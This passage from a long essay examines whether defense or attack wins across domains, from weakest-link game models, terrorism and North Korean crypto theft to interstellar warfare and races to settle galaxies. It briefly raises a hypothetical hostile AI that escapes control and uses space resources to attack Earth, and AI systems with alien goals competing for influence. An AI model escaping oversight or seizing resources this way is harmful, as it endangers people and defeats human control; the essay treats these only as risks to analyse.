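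The table assumes that attacks strike each domain at a fixed rate, but attackers can choose their targets. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models an attacker who needs to break only one link and a defender who must hold them all. The larger force always wins at each link. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one link and chooses it unpredictably, so the defender has to guard every link.

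In the model, each link in a chain adds 1 to the defender's exposure, while a group of n backups, any one of which is enough, adds only 1/n. Attacks earn nothing on average if the defender's stake is at least the attacker's prize multiplied by the total exposure. Suppose the stake is 10 and the prize is 1. With four links, the attacker strikes 40 percent of the time and breaks even on average. With four backups, it strikes 2.5 percent of the time. With a chain of 20 links, it always strikes, and its average profit is half the prize.

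Halving the defender's costs has the same effect as doubling its stake, so it could afford to defend twice as many links. Cheap defense can thus make up for a long chain. But every link in the model costs the same to defend, so counting links probably understates the harm from one unusually expensive link.

Chance also matters. In the version Clark and Konrad analyze in *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), spending more only improves a side's odds. They find that a defender with an advantage on every front still ends up with nothing if there are enough fronts, and sometimes surrenders without a fight. Kovenock and Roberson compare the two versions in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (2010) and note that the attacker in this one spreads its force over all the fronts instead of picking one.

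### Do attackers really move to the weak point?

Terrorism offers some of the best evidence. Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that a $400 bomb did $550 million of damage to the World Trade Center in 1993. He argues that terrorists get such returns by probing for weak spots, such as by testing one airport after another. After narrowly failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA wrote that it had "only to be lucky once."

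Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in the early 1970s. But *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988, found that kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies likewise reduced sieges inside them but increased assassinations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, summarizes a review of five studies, which found that airport security prevented about 6 hijackings per unit of time, while other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined change was not statistically significant.

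Those totals count every incident equally, so they can't show whether the harm also stayed the same. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. Some kinds of attack increased afterward and others decreased, so substitution wasn't automatic.

Ordinary criminals seem to move less often. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. Crime usually didn't move elsewhere, and when it did, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction at the original site. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports from the same review that crime moved in 26 percent of the instances where researchers checked, and nearby places became safer in 27 percent.

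A government planning a conquest is more like a terrorist group than a burglar, because it has a lasting aim and can spend years looking for a gap. But if it has to switch methods, the next one is likely to be less rewarding, since it presumably chose its best method first.

Attackers can also move to another victim. Sandler's figures include no international terrorist attacks on American soil in 1998 or 2000, but 111 and 200 attacks on American interests abroad in those years. He models the resulting incentive as a game between two countries. A country that tightens its security gains 6, but each country loses 4 from the expense and the diverted attacks. If only one country tightens, it gains a net 2 and its neighbor loses 4. Both countries tighten, and each ends up with 6 − 4 − 4 = −2, instead of the 0 each would have had if neither had acted.

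### Societies are not simple chains

Whether one undefended domain is enough to undo the rest depends partly on what counts as losing. In *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) treat all of a government's potential terrorist targets as one weakest-link network. That makes sense if a single successful attack would discredit the government. But a country can lose an embassy or even a city without losing its independence, and an attacker that can destroy a city may still be unable to occupy it.

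In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Hoepman objects that well-designed systems never depend on one part. A plane can land after losing an engine, and a burglar who picks the lock still has to get past the alarm. Detection also limits how often an attack works. If someone forges a payment card, the company can detect the fraud and block the number, so the thief profits only briefly.

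Suppose the society in the example would fall only if two or more domains failed in the same period. With the original probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5, its chance of surviving one period would rise from 49 to 98.5 percent, because it could now survive a failure in the weak domain as long as the other three held.

This result depends heavily on the domains failing independently. Software runs power grids, hospitals and weapons, so a software breach could weaken the other defenses. If a failure in the weak domain lowers each strong domain's chance of holding from 99 to 80 percent, the society's chance of survival drops from 98.5 to 76 percent.

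Russia tried to exploit Ukraine's dependence on satellite communications in February 2022. About an hour before its troops invaded, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's military used. The attack also cut off remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept running on their own. Ukraine's forces switched to other means of communication and held Kyiv.

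Dispersal helps in a different way. If ten isolated communities each have a 49 percent chance of surviving and their fates are independent, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one survives. But on average about five fall. If the attackers take over what those five had, aggression spreads even though gentler values survive somewhere.

### Retaliating somewhere else

A country that is weak in one domain can also threaten to respond in a stronger one, which strategists call cross-domain deterrence. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would face terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Many people took this as a veiled nuclear threat. Iraq didn't use its chemical weapons in the war, possibly because of the warning, but its troops still set more than 600 oil wells on fire.

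Aggressors have weak domains too. The Bulwark's *Iran Showed Us the Future of Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukraine, which can't match Russia's manpower, attacks Russian fuel depots and oil facilities with long-range drones. The damage costs Russia far more than the drones cost Ukraine. An invader's weak domain gives the defender a way to make the invasion expensive, even where the defender can't push the invader back.

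Threats of retaliation work best against large, obvious attacks. No government would bomb a nuclear-armed country over a stolen database, and an attacker can keep each theft small enough that a serious response would seem disproportionate.

### When one gap is enough

One undefended domain restores the advantage of aggression if an attacker can repeatedly take things through it and keep them, and if its gains exceed the resources it uses plus its likely losses from retaliation. The attacker must also gain more this way than it could by peaceful work, like the raiders in the farm example.

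Varian's model of a single contest gives a rough test of whether a domain is open to attack. The test compares the two sides' costs per unit of effort, each relative to what that side stands to gain or lose. If the defender's relative cost is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to do everything it can and still faces attacks.

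Applied to the main domains, the three parts of the condition give roughly these results:

| Form of attack | Can the attacker keep what it takes? | Can it repeat the attack? | Does it gain more than it spends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invading a well-armed country | Yes, if it wins | Rarely | Rarely |
| Nuclear attack | There is little left to keep | Not if the victim can retaliate | No |
| Engineered disease, with no protection for the attacker | No | Perhaps | No |
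| Engineered disease, with the attacker protected | Possibly | Until others have barriers | Possibly |
| Ransom demands by hackers | Yes | Yes | For some gangs |
| Stealing cryptocurrency | Much of it | Yes | Yes |
| Copying secrets | Yes | Often | Often |

A surprise attack can win territory once without making conquest profitable in general, because the attacker may not be able to repeat it. Russia seized Crimea within weeks in 2014, with very few deaths, and kept it. Ukraine then spent eight years rebuilding its army, and Russia suffered enormous losses in its much larger invasion of 2022.

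North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency meets the condition more clearly than any other current example. Hackers linked to the country stole $2.02 billion in 2025, including $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to Fortune (2026). They reached Bybit through the laptop of a developer at another company whose platform Bybit used. In September 2026, investigators suspected them of another large theft (Euronews, *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist*, 2026).

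Lee (2026) reports in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* that North Korean hackers took $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, equal to 22 percent of the country's economic output in 2025. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total for 2026 at $7.4 billion, more than in all the years from 2017 to 2025 combined. Even if laundering fees and frozen accounts took half of that, the rest would equal about 13 percent of the country's annual output. South Korean officials estimated in 2024 that the North had about 8,400 people working on cyberattacks, so the program almost certainly costs far less than it brings in.

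Fortune cites an assessment that North Korea will spend the stolen money on conventional and nuclear weapons. Those weapons protect the thieves, because nobody is likely to invade North Korea to arrest them. Strong defense in one domain can therefore protect an aggressor that profits from attacks in another.

This hasn't made North Korea a rising power. South Korea's economy is more than fifty times as large, and $7.4 billion would be less than half a percent of it. So a gap like this can support a small aggressor indefinitely but would do little for a large one, much as hawks in the Hawk-Dove game do well only while they are rare. Victims can also keep less of their wealth where thieves can reach it.

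Copying secrets is harder to judge, because the owner still has the original. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. Such theft can remove a peaceful country's technological lead, including a lead in defense, without taking any land or money. The most dangerous gap would give an attacker control of the other defenses, for instance through the software that runs a country's weapons.

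Nobody can list every domain in advance, either. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers a future in which AI systems defend Earth but the institutions that control them have no interest in settling space. A hostile AI that escaped could use unclaimed resources in space to build a giant laser or push an asteroid toward Earth. The essay therefore proposes that defenders must use enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from the rest. It applies the same rule to scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet.

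One commenter replied that a huge structure in space would be fragile, so Earth might destroy it with a cheap projectile. The author tended to agree but thought an attacker could build farther away. If the rule is right, a peaceful society has to expand into space and develop dangerous technologies before a rival does in order to stay safe, which would take away much of the freedom that strong defenses were supposed to provide.

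## Could settled star systems and galaxies be defended?

Distance protected the Andaman Islanders until other people built better ships. It might protect settlements in space permanently, because no ship can travel faster than light. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) analyzes a war between two civilizations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda, a galaxy about 2.5 million light-years away.

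He assumes that neither side is more than about ten times as strong as the other, that each can use the energy of its whole galaxy, that both have reached the limits of technology, and that nobody can travel faster than light. He leaves out diplomacy and espionage, and warns that he is not a physicist. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more energy than a well-prepared defender, and probably more than it could gain by taking the defender's galaxy.

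### Lasers aimed at the distant past

The attacker's most powerful weapon would be a laser powered by Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around stars. By combining the output of many spheres, the attacker could focus 10^35 watts, about 1 percent of the Milky Way's starlight, on a single spot in the other galaxy. The victims would get no warning, because the first light to reach them would be the beam.

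Millidge writes that this laser would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds, and Rob Wiblin, who presented the essay in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, says a few microseconds. Breaking up the planet takes about 10^32 joules, so the laser would actually need about a millisecond. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since nobody could react in a millisecond either.

The essay also understates how hard the laser would be to build. Millidge suggests mirrors thousands of kilometers across, but he calculates that a telescope array would have to span 100 times the distance from Earth to the sun to make out a 1-kilometer region in Andromeda. The same physics limits a laser, so hitting a spot 300 kilometers wide at that distance would take an array about 50 million kilometers across. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review of the essay, catches this error but gives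 an array size that is thousands of times too large. Even the mirrors Millidge suggests would endanger planets, because a beam that spread to several million kilometers wide would still destroy Earth within minutes.

The laser's main weakness is its aim. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a space habitat with engines could be almost anywhere by then.

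The table compares this attack with one from a neighboring star. It assumes that the target changed its velocity by 1 kilometer per second, in a direction the attacker can't predict, just after the attacker last saw it.

| | Attack from 4 light-years away | Attack from 2.5 million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when the laser arrives | 8 years | 5 million years |
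| How far the target may have strayed | 250 million km | 17 light-years |
| Energy needed to vaporize a meter of steel anywhere in that area | The sun's output for 1 year | The sun's output for 400 billion years |
| Longest possible warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 5 months | 278,000 years |

A civilization with billions of suns would have enough energy to hit one such habitat from another galaxy, but not enough to hit billions of them. At 10^35 watts, delivering the same dose to the whole disk of the Milky Way would take around 13 billion years.

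Millidge therefore advises defenders to take the hydrogen out of their stars and spread it among billions of habitats on changing orbits. The physics review objects that scattered habitats can't be hidden, because they give off as much waste heat as crowded ones. But they don't need to be hidden to evade a laser, because the heat shows only where a habitat was millions of years earlier. The review's objection to sheltering behind a black hole, another of Millidge's ideas, is stronger, because the hole's gravity would bend passing light toward the region behind it.

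### Projectiles and invasion fleets

To hit a moving target, an attacker would need a weapon that can steer. Millidge considers projectiles that travel at 90 percent of light speed or more and destroy whatever they hit by the force of the collision. They could use up-to-date information to select targets as they approached.

Projectiles would also arrive after their own light, unlike a laser beam. At 90 percent of light speed, a projectile lags behind its light by one-ninth of the light's travel time. Defenders who see one a light-year away have about six weeks to respond, and those who see one a light-hour away have less than seven minutes. They would therefore need sensors far outside the galaxy, and lasers that could fire at the projectiles those sensors detected.

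Instead of destroying the projectile, defenders could damage its steering and push it slightly off course. Space is so empty that it would then almost certainly miss everything. The physics review objects that the push would have to be large. It estimates that defenders a light-hour away would need about 10^20 joules to make a million-tonne projectile miss a target 100 kilometers across. But launching that projectile takes more than 10^26 joules, a million times as much. The review overstates the time available because it ignores the hour that light takes to reach the defenders. With this corrected, the push must be about 20 times stronger, but the defense still has a huge advantage.

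Attackers could try to overwhelm the defenses with numbers. Millidge thinks a galaxy could launch trillions or quintillions of projectiles, and that a defensive system might handle hundreds or thousands a second. If the attack were spread over a million years, a trillion projectiles would arrive at a rate of about one every 30 seconds, but a quintillion would arrive at more than 30,000 a second. Attackers would do better to make the projectiles arrive together, after lasers had destroyed the fixed defenses. So the outcome depends on how many separate defensive systems survive the first strike, and Millidge has no firm estimate of that.

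An invasion fleet also has to stop. To slow from 90 percent of light speed to a stop using rockets with exhaust at a tenth of light speed, a ship must start with about 2.5 million times its final mass. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Millidge, 2026) proposes a better method for peaceful settlers, a magnetic field that drags against the thin gas between galaxies, so fuel may not be the main obstacle. But the drag would make the ships glow, and the defenders could see them as they slowed down over hundreds or thousands of light-years. The defenders would also have a galaxy's industry around them, while the invaders' nearest supplies would be millions of years away.

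### Where attack could still pay

Millidge allows for two main exceptions. An attacker that hated its neighbor might not care what the war cost. And a young or careless civilization that kept everything it owned around stars and planets might lose most of it in a surprise attack. Humanity is even more vulnerable because it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Millidge is somewhat reassured that life on Earth has been visible from other galaxies for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has destroyed it. This is evidence against neighbors who attack any living planet, but not against ones who wait for a technological rival, because Earth has had radio for little more than a century.

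Defense is also much weaker within a galaxy. In the table, the attacker needs about 400 billion times less energy to hit a dodging target at the nearest star than to hit one in Andromeda. Millidge thinks defenders in neighboring star systems would keep a small advantage at best. Gwern's *Colder Wars* says a first strike was so tempting early in the Cold War because an attacker could strike everywhere at once, with devastating weapons that nobody could stop or detect in time. Lasers between neighboring stars come close to meeting those conditions. A peaceful star system might lose to an aggressive one long before either had to deal with another galaxy.

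Even between galaxies, defense may require more sacrifice than the energy figures suggest. The most efficient structures, such as Dyson spheres, could be easy to hit because they can't move fast enough to dodge. A civilization that scatters gives up some of that efficiency, and Millidge adds that it would think more slowly because messages between its parts would take longer. It would bear these losses every year, whether or not anyone attacked. Like the owners in the farm example, it might eventually decide that the threat had passed and move back to the stars.

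Millidge assumes that attacker and defender are equally strong. This is a reasonable way to measure the advantage of defense, so the physics review's objection that it makes his result circular seems too harsh. But real rivals might be very unequal. If attackers need a hundred times the defender's resources, a civilization with one galaxy is safe from its equals but not necessarily from a rival with a thousand galaxies. Most of those galaxies would be much farther away than Andromeda, which would help the defender.

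Unknown physics could overturn this result. If wormholes were possible, a single probe that slipped past the defenses could carry one end of a wormhole, and an army could follow through it. Millidge assumes such things are impossible, and physicists have no strong evidence that they are possible. But his predictions rely on the physics of the 2020s, and the civilizations at war might have studied physics for millions of years.

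In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that space combat favors defense "in most respects" at about 80 percent. The figure is his own judgment and excludes vacuum decay. Carlsmith said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident that defense has the advantage, and that his reaction is "Wow." If they are wrong, he fears that no treaty could stop an arms race with locust-like agents, because such agents would enjoy building weapons for their own sake.

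### Satellites near Earth

Space gives defenders much less protection near Earth, where a missile can reach a satellite in minutes and most satellites follow predictable orbits. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), by US Space Force major Brian Goodman, argues that attackers increasingly have the advantage there. Goodman follows Van Evera in using "offense-dominant" to mean that attacking is "easier than usual." He attributes the shift to cheaper weapons, more maneuverable spacecraft and better tracking, which leaves satellites unable to avoid detection.

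His main examples compare the cost of a system with the cost of attacking it. The 24 satellites that GPS needs would cost about $11.9 billion at current prices, but in one experiment a $420 radio jammed a drone's GPS at close range. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with a missile shot that cost $40 million to $60 million.

These comparisons exaggerate the attacker's advantage. A jammer blocks a signal in one area and leaves the satellites unharmed. The satellite destroyed in 2008 had already failed and had no defenses. A target's price also doesn't show how much it would cost to protect. Goodman recommends defensive technology and tactics, which would make little sense if protection were hopeless.

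Other military writers think defense could have the advantage in space, or already has it. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls offense dominance in orbit a misperception that makes governments arm against each other. The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* applies the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's view that defense is the stronger form of war. It recommends hardened, maneuverable satellites with backups, but concedes that current satellites can't make good use of defense's advantages.

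Large numbers of small satellites may be the best defense so far. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations with thousands of satellites have shifted the balance decisively toward defense. A $40 million missile is worth firing at a $500 million satellite, but not at one of several thousand that cost perhaps $1 million each. This is a small-scale version of Millidge's advice to scatter. Goodman replies that some military missions can't move to small satellites, so the balance probably differs by mission. Burdette (2025) examines how much each mission in a possible war over Taiwan depends on satellites and how well those satellites would withstand an attack.

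Settlers would be in danger until they had scattered widely, because their first bases would probably be few, fragile and easy to find. If attacking is an advantage during that early stage, the civilization that later fills the galaxy may be the one that attacked.

### Galaxies that move out of reach

Over very long periods, the expansion of the universe will give most galaxies a perfect defense. The expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything launched from here to catch them. Millidge estimates that perhaps one galaxy a year passes permanently out of reach.

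By his estimate, probes that left now at 90 percent of light speed could reach galaxies up to about 15 billion light-years away. But settlers more than halfway to that limit could never send a message home, because the expansion of the universe would outpace it. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, about seven-eighths of the reachable universe lies in that outer region. Settlers there and the civilization that sent them could not later attack each other.

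Galaxies bound together by gravity will stay within reach of each other, so civilizations in neighbors like the Milky Way and Andromeda could threaten each other indefinitely. Defenders there would have the most need to scatter and keep constant watch. Those in small, isolated groups of galaxies would need to worry only about enemies inside their group.

If Millidge is broadly right, taking an occupied galaxy is vastly harder than taking an empty one. He thinks a few tonnes of self-replicating machinery could settle an empty galaxy, though settlers might have to send hundreds of copies to be sure one survived the trip. Even quintillions of projectiles might fail against a prepared civilization. Wiblin expects a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever colonized it first, after a land grab lasting perhaps a few million years. He adds that if a civilization objected to its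 neighbor's behavior, it could probably change that behavior with fewer resources through trade than through war.

If settled galaxies could be defended, the result would be peace, but aggressors would not become rarer. The selection argument depends on peaceful societies outgrowing attackers, and once every galaxy has an owner, nobody has much room left to grow. Aggressors that waste energy on hopeless wars would have less for other uses but would keep their galaxies, and those that stop attacking would lose nothing. Each side's share of the universe would therefore stay roughly the same as when settlement ended.

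## Can the fastest expanders win without attacking anyone?

Suppose two populations start at equal size, behind defenses that neither can break. One grows at 3 percent a year and the other at 2 percent. After 500 years the faster one is about 130 times as large, although neither has attacked the other. The slower population has grown about 20,000-fold, but it now makes up less than 1 percent of the total.

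A defensive advantage doesn't narrow this gap, because it only penalizes attackers. It also may not keep the slower population safe forever. If resources grow in proportion to population and an attacker needs a hundred times as many resources as the defender, the faster side has enough after about 470 years.

Growth also requires unclaimed land. If the land can hold a thousand times as many people as the two populations start with, they fill it in about 254 years, and the slower one ends up with about 8 percent. With good defenses, it can keep that share indefinitely. The share that a gentler way of life loses to a faster one depends on the difference in their growth rates and on how long unclaimed land remains.

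### Hanson's race for the stars

Hanson worked out what such a race would select for in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Settlers send out "seeds," each of which flies to a star, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. The first seed to land owns the star, defense costs aside. Three quantities describe each generation:

- x is the distance a seed travels.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, including both the years of growth at the star and the flight.
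- G is the average number of a colony's seeds that found new colonies when no rival has got there first.

The lineage at the leading edge is the one with the highest average speed, x/T, among those with G of at least 1. A lineage with G below 1 dies out. If G is above 1, some descendants can leave earlier or fly farther, which makes them faster but leaves them with fewer surviving successors. Those descendants pull ahead. This continues until each colony at the front has one surviving successor on average, however many seeds it launches.

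A made-up example shows how strong the pressure is. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of them are lost every 10 light-years. The longer settlers stay at a star, the more seeds they can build, though growth slows as the best materials run out.

| Years spent at the star | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
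|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 30 light-years | 110 | 27% |
| 100 | 256 | 80 light-years | 260 | 31% |
| 150 | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 350 | 29% |

Settlers who stay 100 years at each star expand fastest. A second group could also stay 100 years but keep half of each star's resources for its own enjoyment. It would launch 128 seeds, each able to travel 70 light-years, and its average speed would be only about 5 percent lower. Selection at the front would still favor settlers who put that half into expansion, even though doing so adds very little speed.

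In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes life on the frontier as hard and without luxuries, like that of most wild animals. He explicitly assumes that defending a settled star takes few resources and that invading one uses more resources than it gains. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years.

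Secure possession makes this race more intense. If a star stays useful for a million years and its owner has a 10 percent chance of losing it in any century, the first arrival can expect to hold it for about ten centuries, compared with all 10,000 if nobody can ever take it. Arriving first is then a thousand times as valuable, so settlers have reason to spend far more on speed. Under the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 1, each racer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal racers would then together spend half of what the prize is worth, and ten would spend 90 percent. Easy conquest would weaken the incentive, because a slow, rich civilization could later take the star from the fast, poor one that reached it first.

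Hanson does allow that other values could survive behind the front. Settlers who used everything to chase the front would leave behind abandoned colonies and stripped stars. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of its resources with colonists who stay put. Those colonists could fill the region behind the front, and Hanson expects the first ones to repel invaders indefinitely. Selection acts only weakly against leaving them there, so they could value almost anything.

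### Racing first and spending later

Carl Shulman developed a similar idea into a fuller reply in 2012. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

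The extra burden would be tiny. A self-replicating probe must already carry an AI system, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge. Instructions about what to do after the race might add a billionth to that store, and the store might be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that the instructions would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts and arrive about four days later. Collisions with dust and uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

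Even a tiny handicap would be decisive in an endless race. But the reachable universe is finite, so selection has limited time to work.

The Eudaimonians also wouldn't have to copy every wasteful act of the Locusts. Early on, burning one star's resources might win many others, so both groups would do it. As the universe filled up and there was less left to win, the Eudaimonians could stop, while the Locusts might go on dismantling solar systems for a minute chance of reaching the front.

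Finally, Shulman argues that computers can correct nearly all copying errors by comparing several copies, which leaves few mutations for selection to act on. If each of three copies of an instruction has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, a majority vote fails about three times in a trillion.

Hanson largely agreed. He replied that settlers who hold much of the early frontier can end up with much of the resources nobody has burned, provided they first compete as aggressively as everyone else. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems right about the probe, but the people who launch it must still agree on what it should do at the end before a less thoughtful rival leaves.

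### How much would a race burn?

Shulman's case is strongest if reaching high speed takes few resources. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) calculates the energy a race would take, assuming that nobody can profitably seize a claimed resource because its owner could destroy it first. If settlers turn a share f of their launch resources into probes and convert the rest into energy, the probes' speed is c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. The table applies this formula to a trip of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

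| Share of launch resources burned for energy | Speed (share of light speed) | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 1,155 million years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 1,005 million years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 1,000 million years |

Going from 50 to 90 percent saves 150 million years, while going from 90 to 99 percent saves only 5 million more. Even the smaller saving could decide who gets a galaxy.

Dust and gas probably limit a probe's speed before then. At 94 percent of light speed, interstellar gas would heat each square meter of the probe's front with about 150 kilowatts, more than a hundred times the strength of sunlight at Earth. Heavier shielding helps up to a point, but once both racers reach the highest speed their probes can survive, neither gains anything by burning more fuel.

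Sandberg estimates that converting the mass of one solar system perfectly into energy would provide enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at 96 percent of light speed. He concludes that even the fastest feasible expansion would use a very small share of the resources it reached.

This differs from Hanson's result mainly because the trips are longer. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years, so settlers must stop often to rebuild. In the made-up example, with 80 light-years per hop, they would need about 1,250 generations to cross the Milky Way. Sandberg's probes can fly directly to another galaxy and then spread to its stars. With so few generations, selection has much less opportunity to act, and the probes have much less reason to strip each star along the way.

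If two equally advanced groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target, unless the richer group is surprised or both reach the speed limit. But growing nearby first can be better than leaving at once. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its weaker rival would take 361 years by the direct route, but arrives after 214 years if it first collects resources from nearby stars.

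Sandberg acknowledges that racing could cause serious waste. Racers at the speed limit might launch huge numbers of unreliable probes in the hope that a few succeed. Groups that have spread too far apart can no longer enforce an agreement, so bad rules made at the start could last. If resources are worth most in the far future, when a colder universe would allow more computation per unit of energy, using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

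### Rivals who want only to grow

Shulman's reply is an example of a more general idea, which Paul Christiano (2019) discusses in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He considers a world shared by humans and AI systems with alien goals. The assumption is that whatever such an AI does to shape the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible influence," meaning power they can use for any purpose later. If an AI with the goal of making paperclips builds factories and saves the profits, humans can do the same. People with good values would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with.

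Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on while looking for exceptions, and he lists eleven. For example, humans need a livable planet, and a machine might threaten that without endangering itself. A reckless group can also take risks with everyone's survival that a careful group won't copy.

Carlsmith separates these exceptions from ordinary wasteful races, though writers on the subject often lump the two together. Suppose a civilization that wants happy lives races against one that wants paperclips, and both burn galaxies to go faster. Neither wants the waste for its own sake, so both would benefit from an agreement to slow down and have more left over, though it might be hard to enforce.

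Locusts, by contrast, have no later use for a galaxy, so they lose nothing by burning one and have no reason to accept an offer to slow down and share the resources saved.

Suppose ten galaxies lie in a row, and a settler can beat the locusts to each one only by burning all of the previous one. A civilization that copies the locusts burns nine galaxies and keeps the last, while one that refuses keeps the first and loses the other nine. Both end up with one usable galaxy, so copying gains nothing. If winning each galaxy instead takes only a tenth of the previous one, the civilization that copies the locusts ends up with the equivalent of 9.1 galaxies, and copying works well. Sandberg's figures suggest that the real fraction would be far smaller, at least if probes can make long trips.

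Carlsmith mentions other ways in which good values might be slower or weaker:

- Moral rules may forbid lying, exploitation or other methods that a rival is willing to use.
- A society that cares what its descendants value has to spend resources on preventing its values from drifting, while an indifferent one saves that expense.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- An agent that never stops to reflect may move first, even if it would regret the result on reflection.

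He treats competitiveness as dependent on the environment. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, so the values that do best in a settlement race might do badly elsewhere. He also thinks a locust future might keep some things of value. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build starships, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence, though nobody knows whether it does.

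Greenblatt gave defense about an 80 percent chance of having the advantage in space combat, and thinks leaving locusts completely unrestrained would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's expected value. That estimate seems to be based mainly on the chance that locusts could attack successfully. If they can take most unclaimed galaxies by arriving first, the loss could be much larger, even if every settled galaxy is safe from attack.

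### Does concern about suffering slow expansion?

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) argues that because some values encourage expansion more than others, the civilizations that control the most space should, all else equal, have values that favor grabbing it. The essay treats this as almost trivially true and the strength of the effect as the real uncertainty. Its main reason for doubt is Shulman's argument that groups with very different aims may all want to settle first and decide later.

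Concern about suffering may be harder to postpone than a wish for happiness, because settlers can create happy lives after the race but can't undo pain the race caused. If the AI systems that run new colonies can suffer, a society that cares about this must spend time designing systems that don't, or expand with fewer of them. It may also need to prepare to meet other civilizations, since a war or a threat could cause suffering on a huge scale. People who worry most about suffering also tend to doubt that humanity should settle space at all. For these reasons, the essay suggests that the most powerful civilizations may not care much about suffering.

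The size of this handicap depends on whether it is a single delay or a permanent burden. A society might spend a century designing machines that don't suffer and then expand as fast as anyone. Because of that delay, it would lose almost nothing to a civilization that started a billion light-years away, but it could lose nearly every unclaimed star to a rival on its own planet that launched immediately and expanded at the same speed. If these machines are also 5 percent slower, the society keeps losing ground for as long as the race lasts.

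One reader of the essay thought that selection would be extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within one, noting that the people seeking control of advanced AI seem only somewhat more grasping than average. Another pointed out that if even mildly ambitious civilizations can travel at nearly the speed of light, the most ambitious can hardly go faster. A third imagined that the most advanced technology might require creating minds that suffer, in which case societies that refused to do so would fall behind. Nobody has estimated the handicap in any detail, so the selection pressure is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would change the outcome.

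### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A peaceful race could also take place on Earth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without using force. Ordinarily, a larger economy doesn't necessarily grow faster. But advanced AI could let a country turn output into more labor by building computers and robots, which then produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets bigger, although most economists don't expect AI to raise growth that much.

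The essay illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose there are two isolated economies, one with 60 percent of world output that initially grows at 6 percent a year, and one with 40 percent that initially grows at 4 percent. The larger economy's share rises to 69 percent after 10 years, 86 percent after 15 and 98 percent after 16 and a half. The equation breaks down soon afterward, when it gives infinite output, but the smaller economy's share is already negligible by then.

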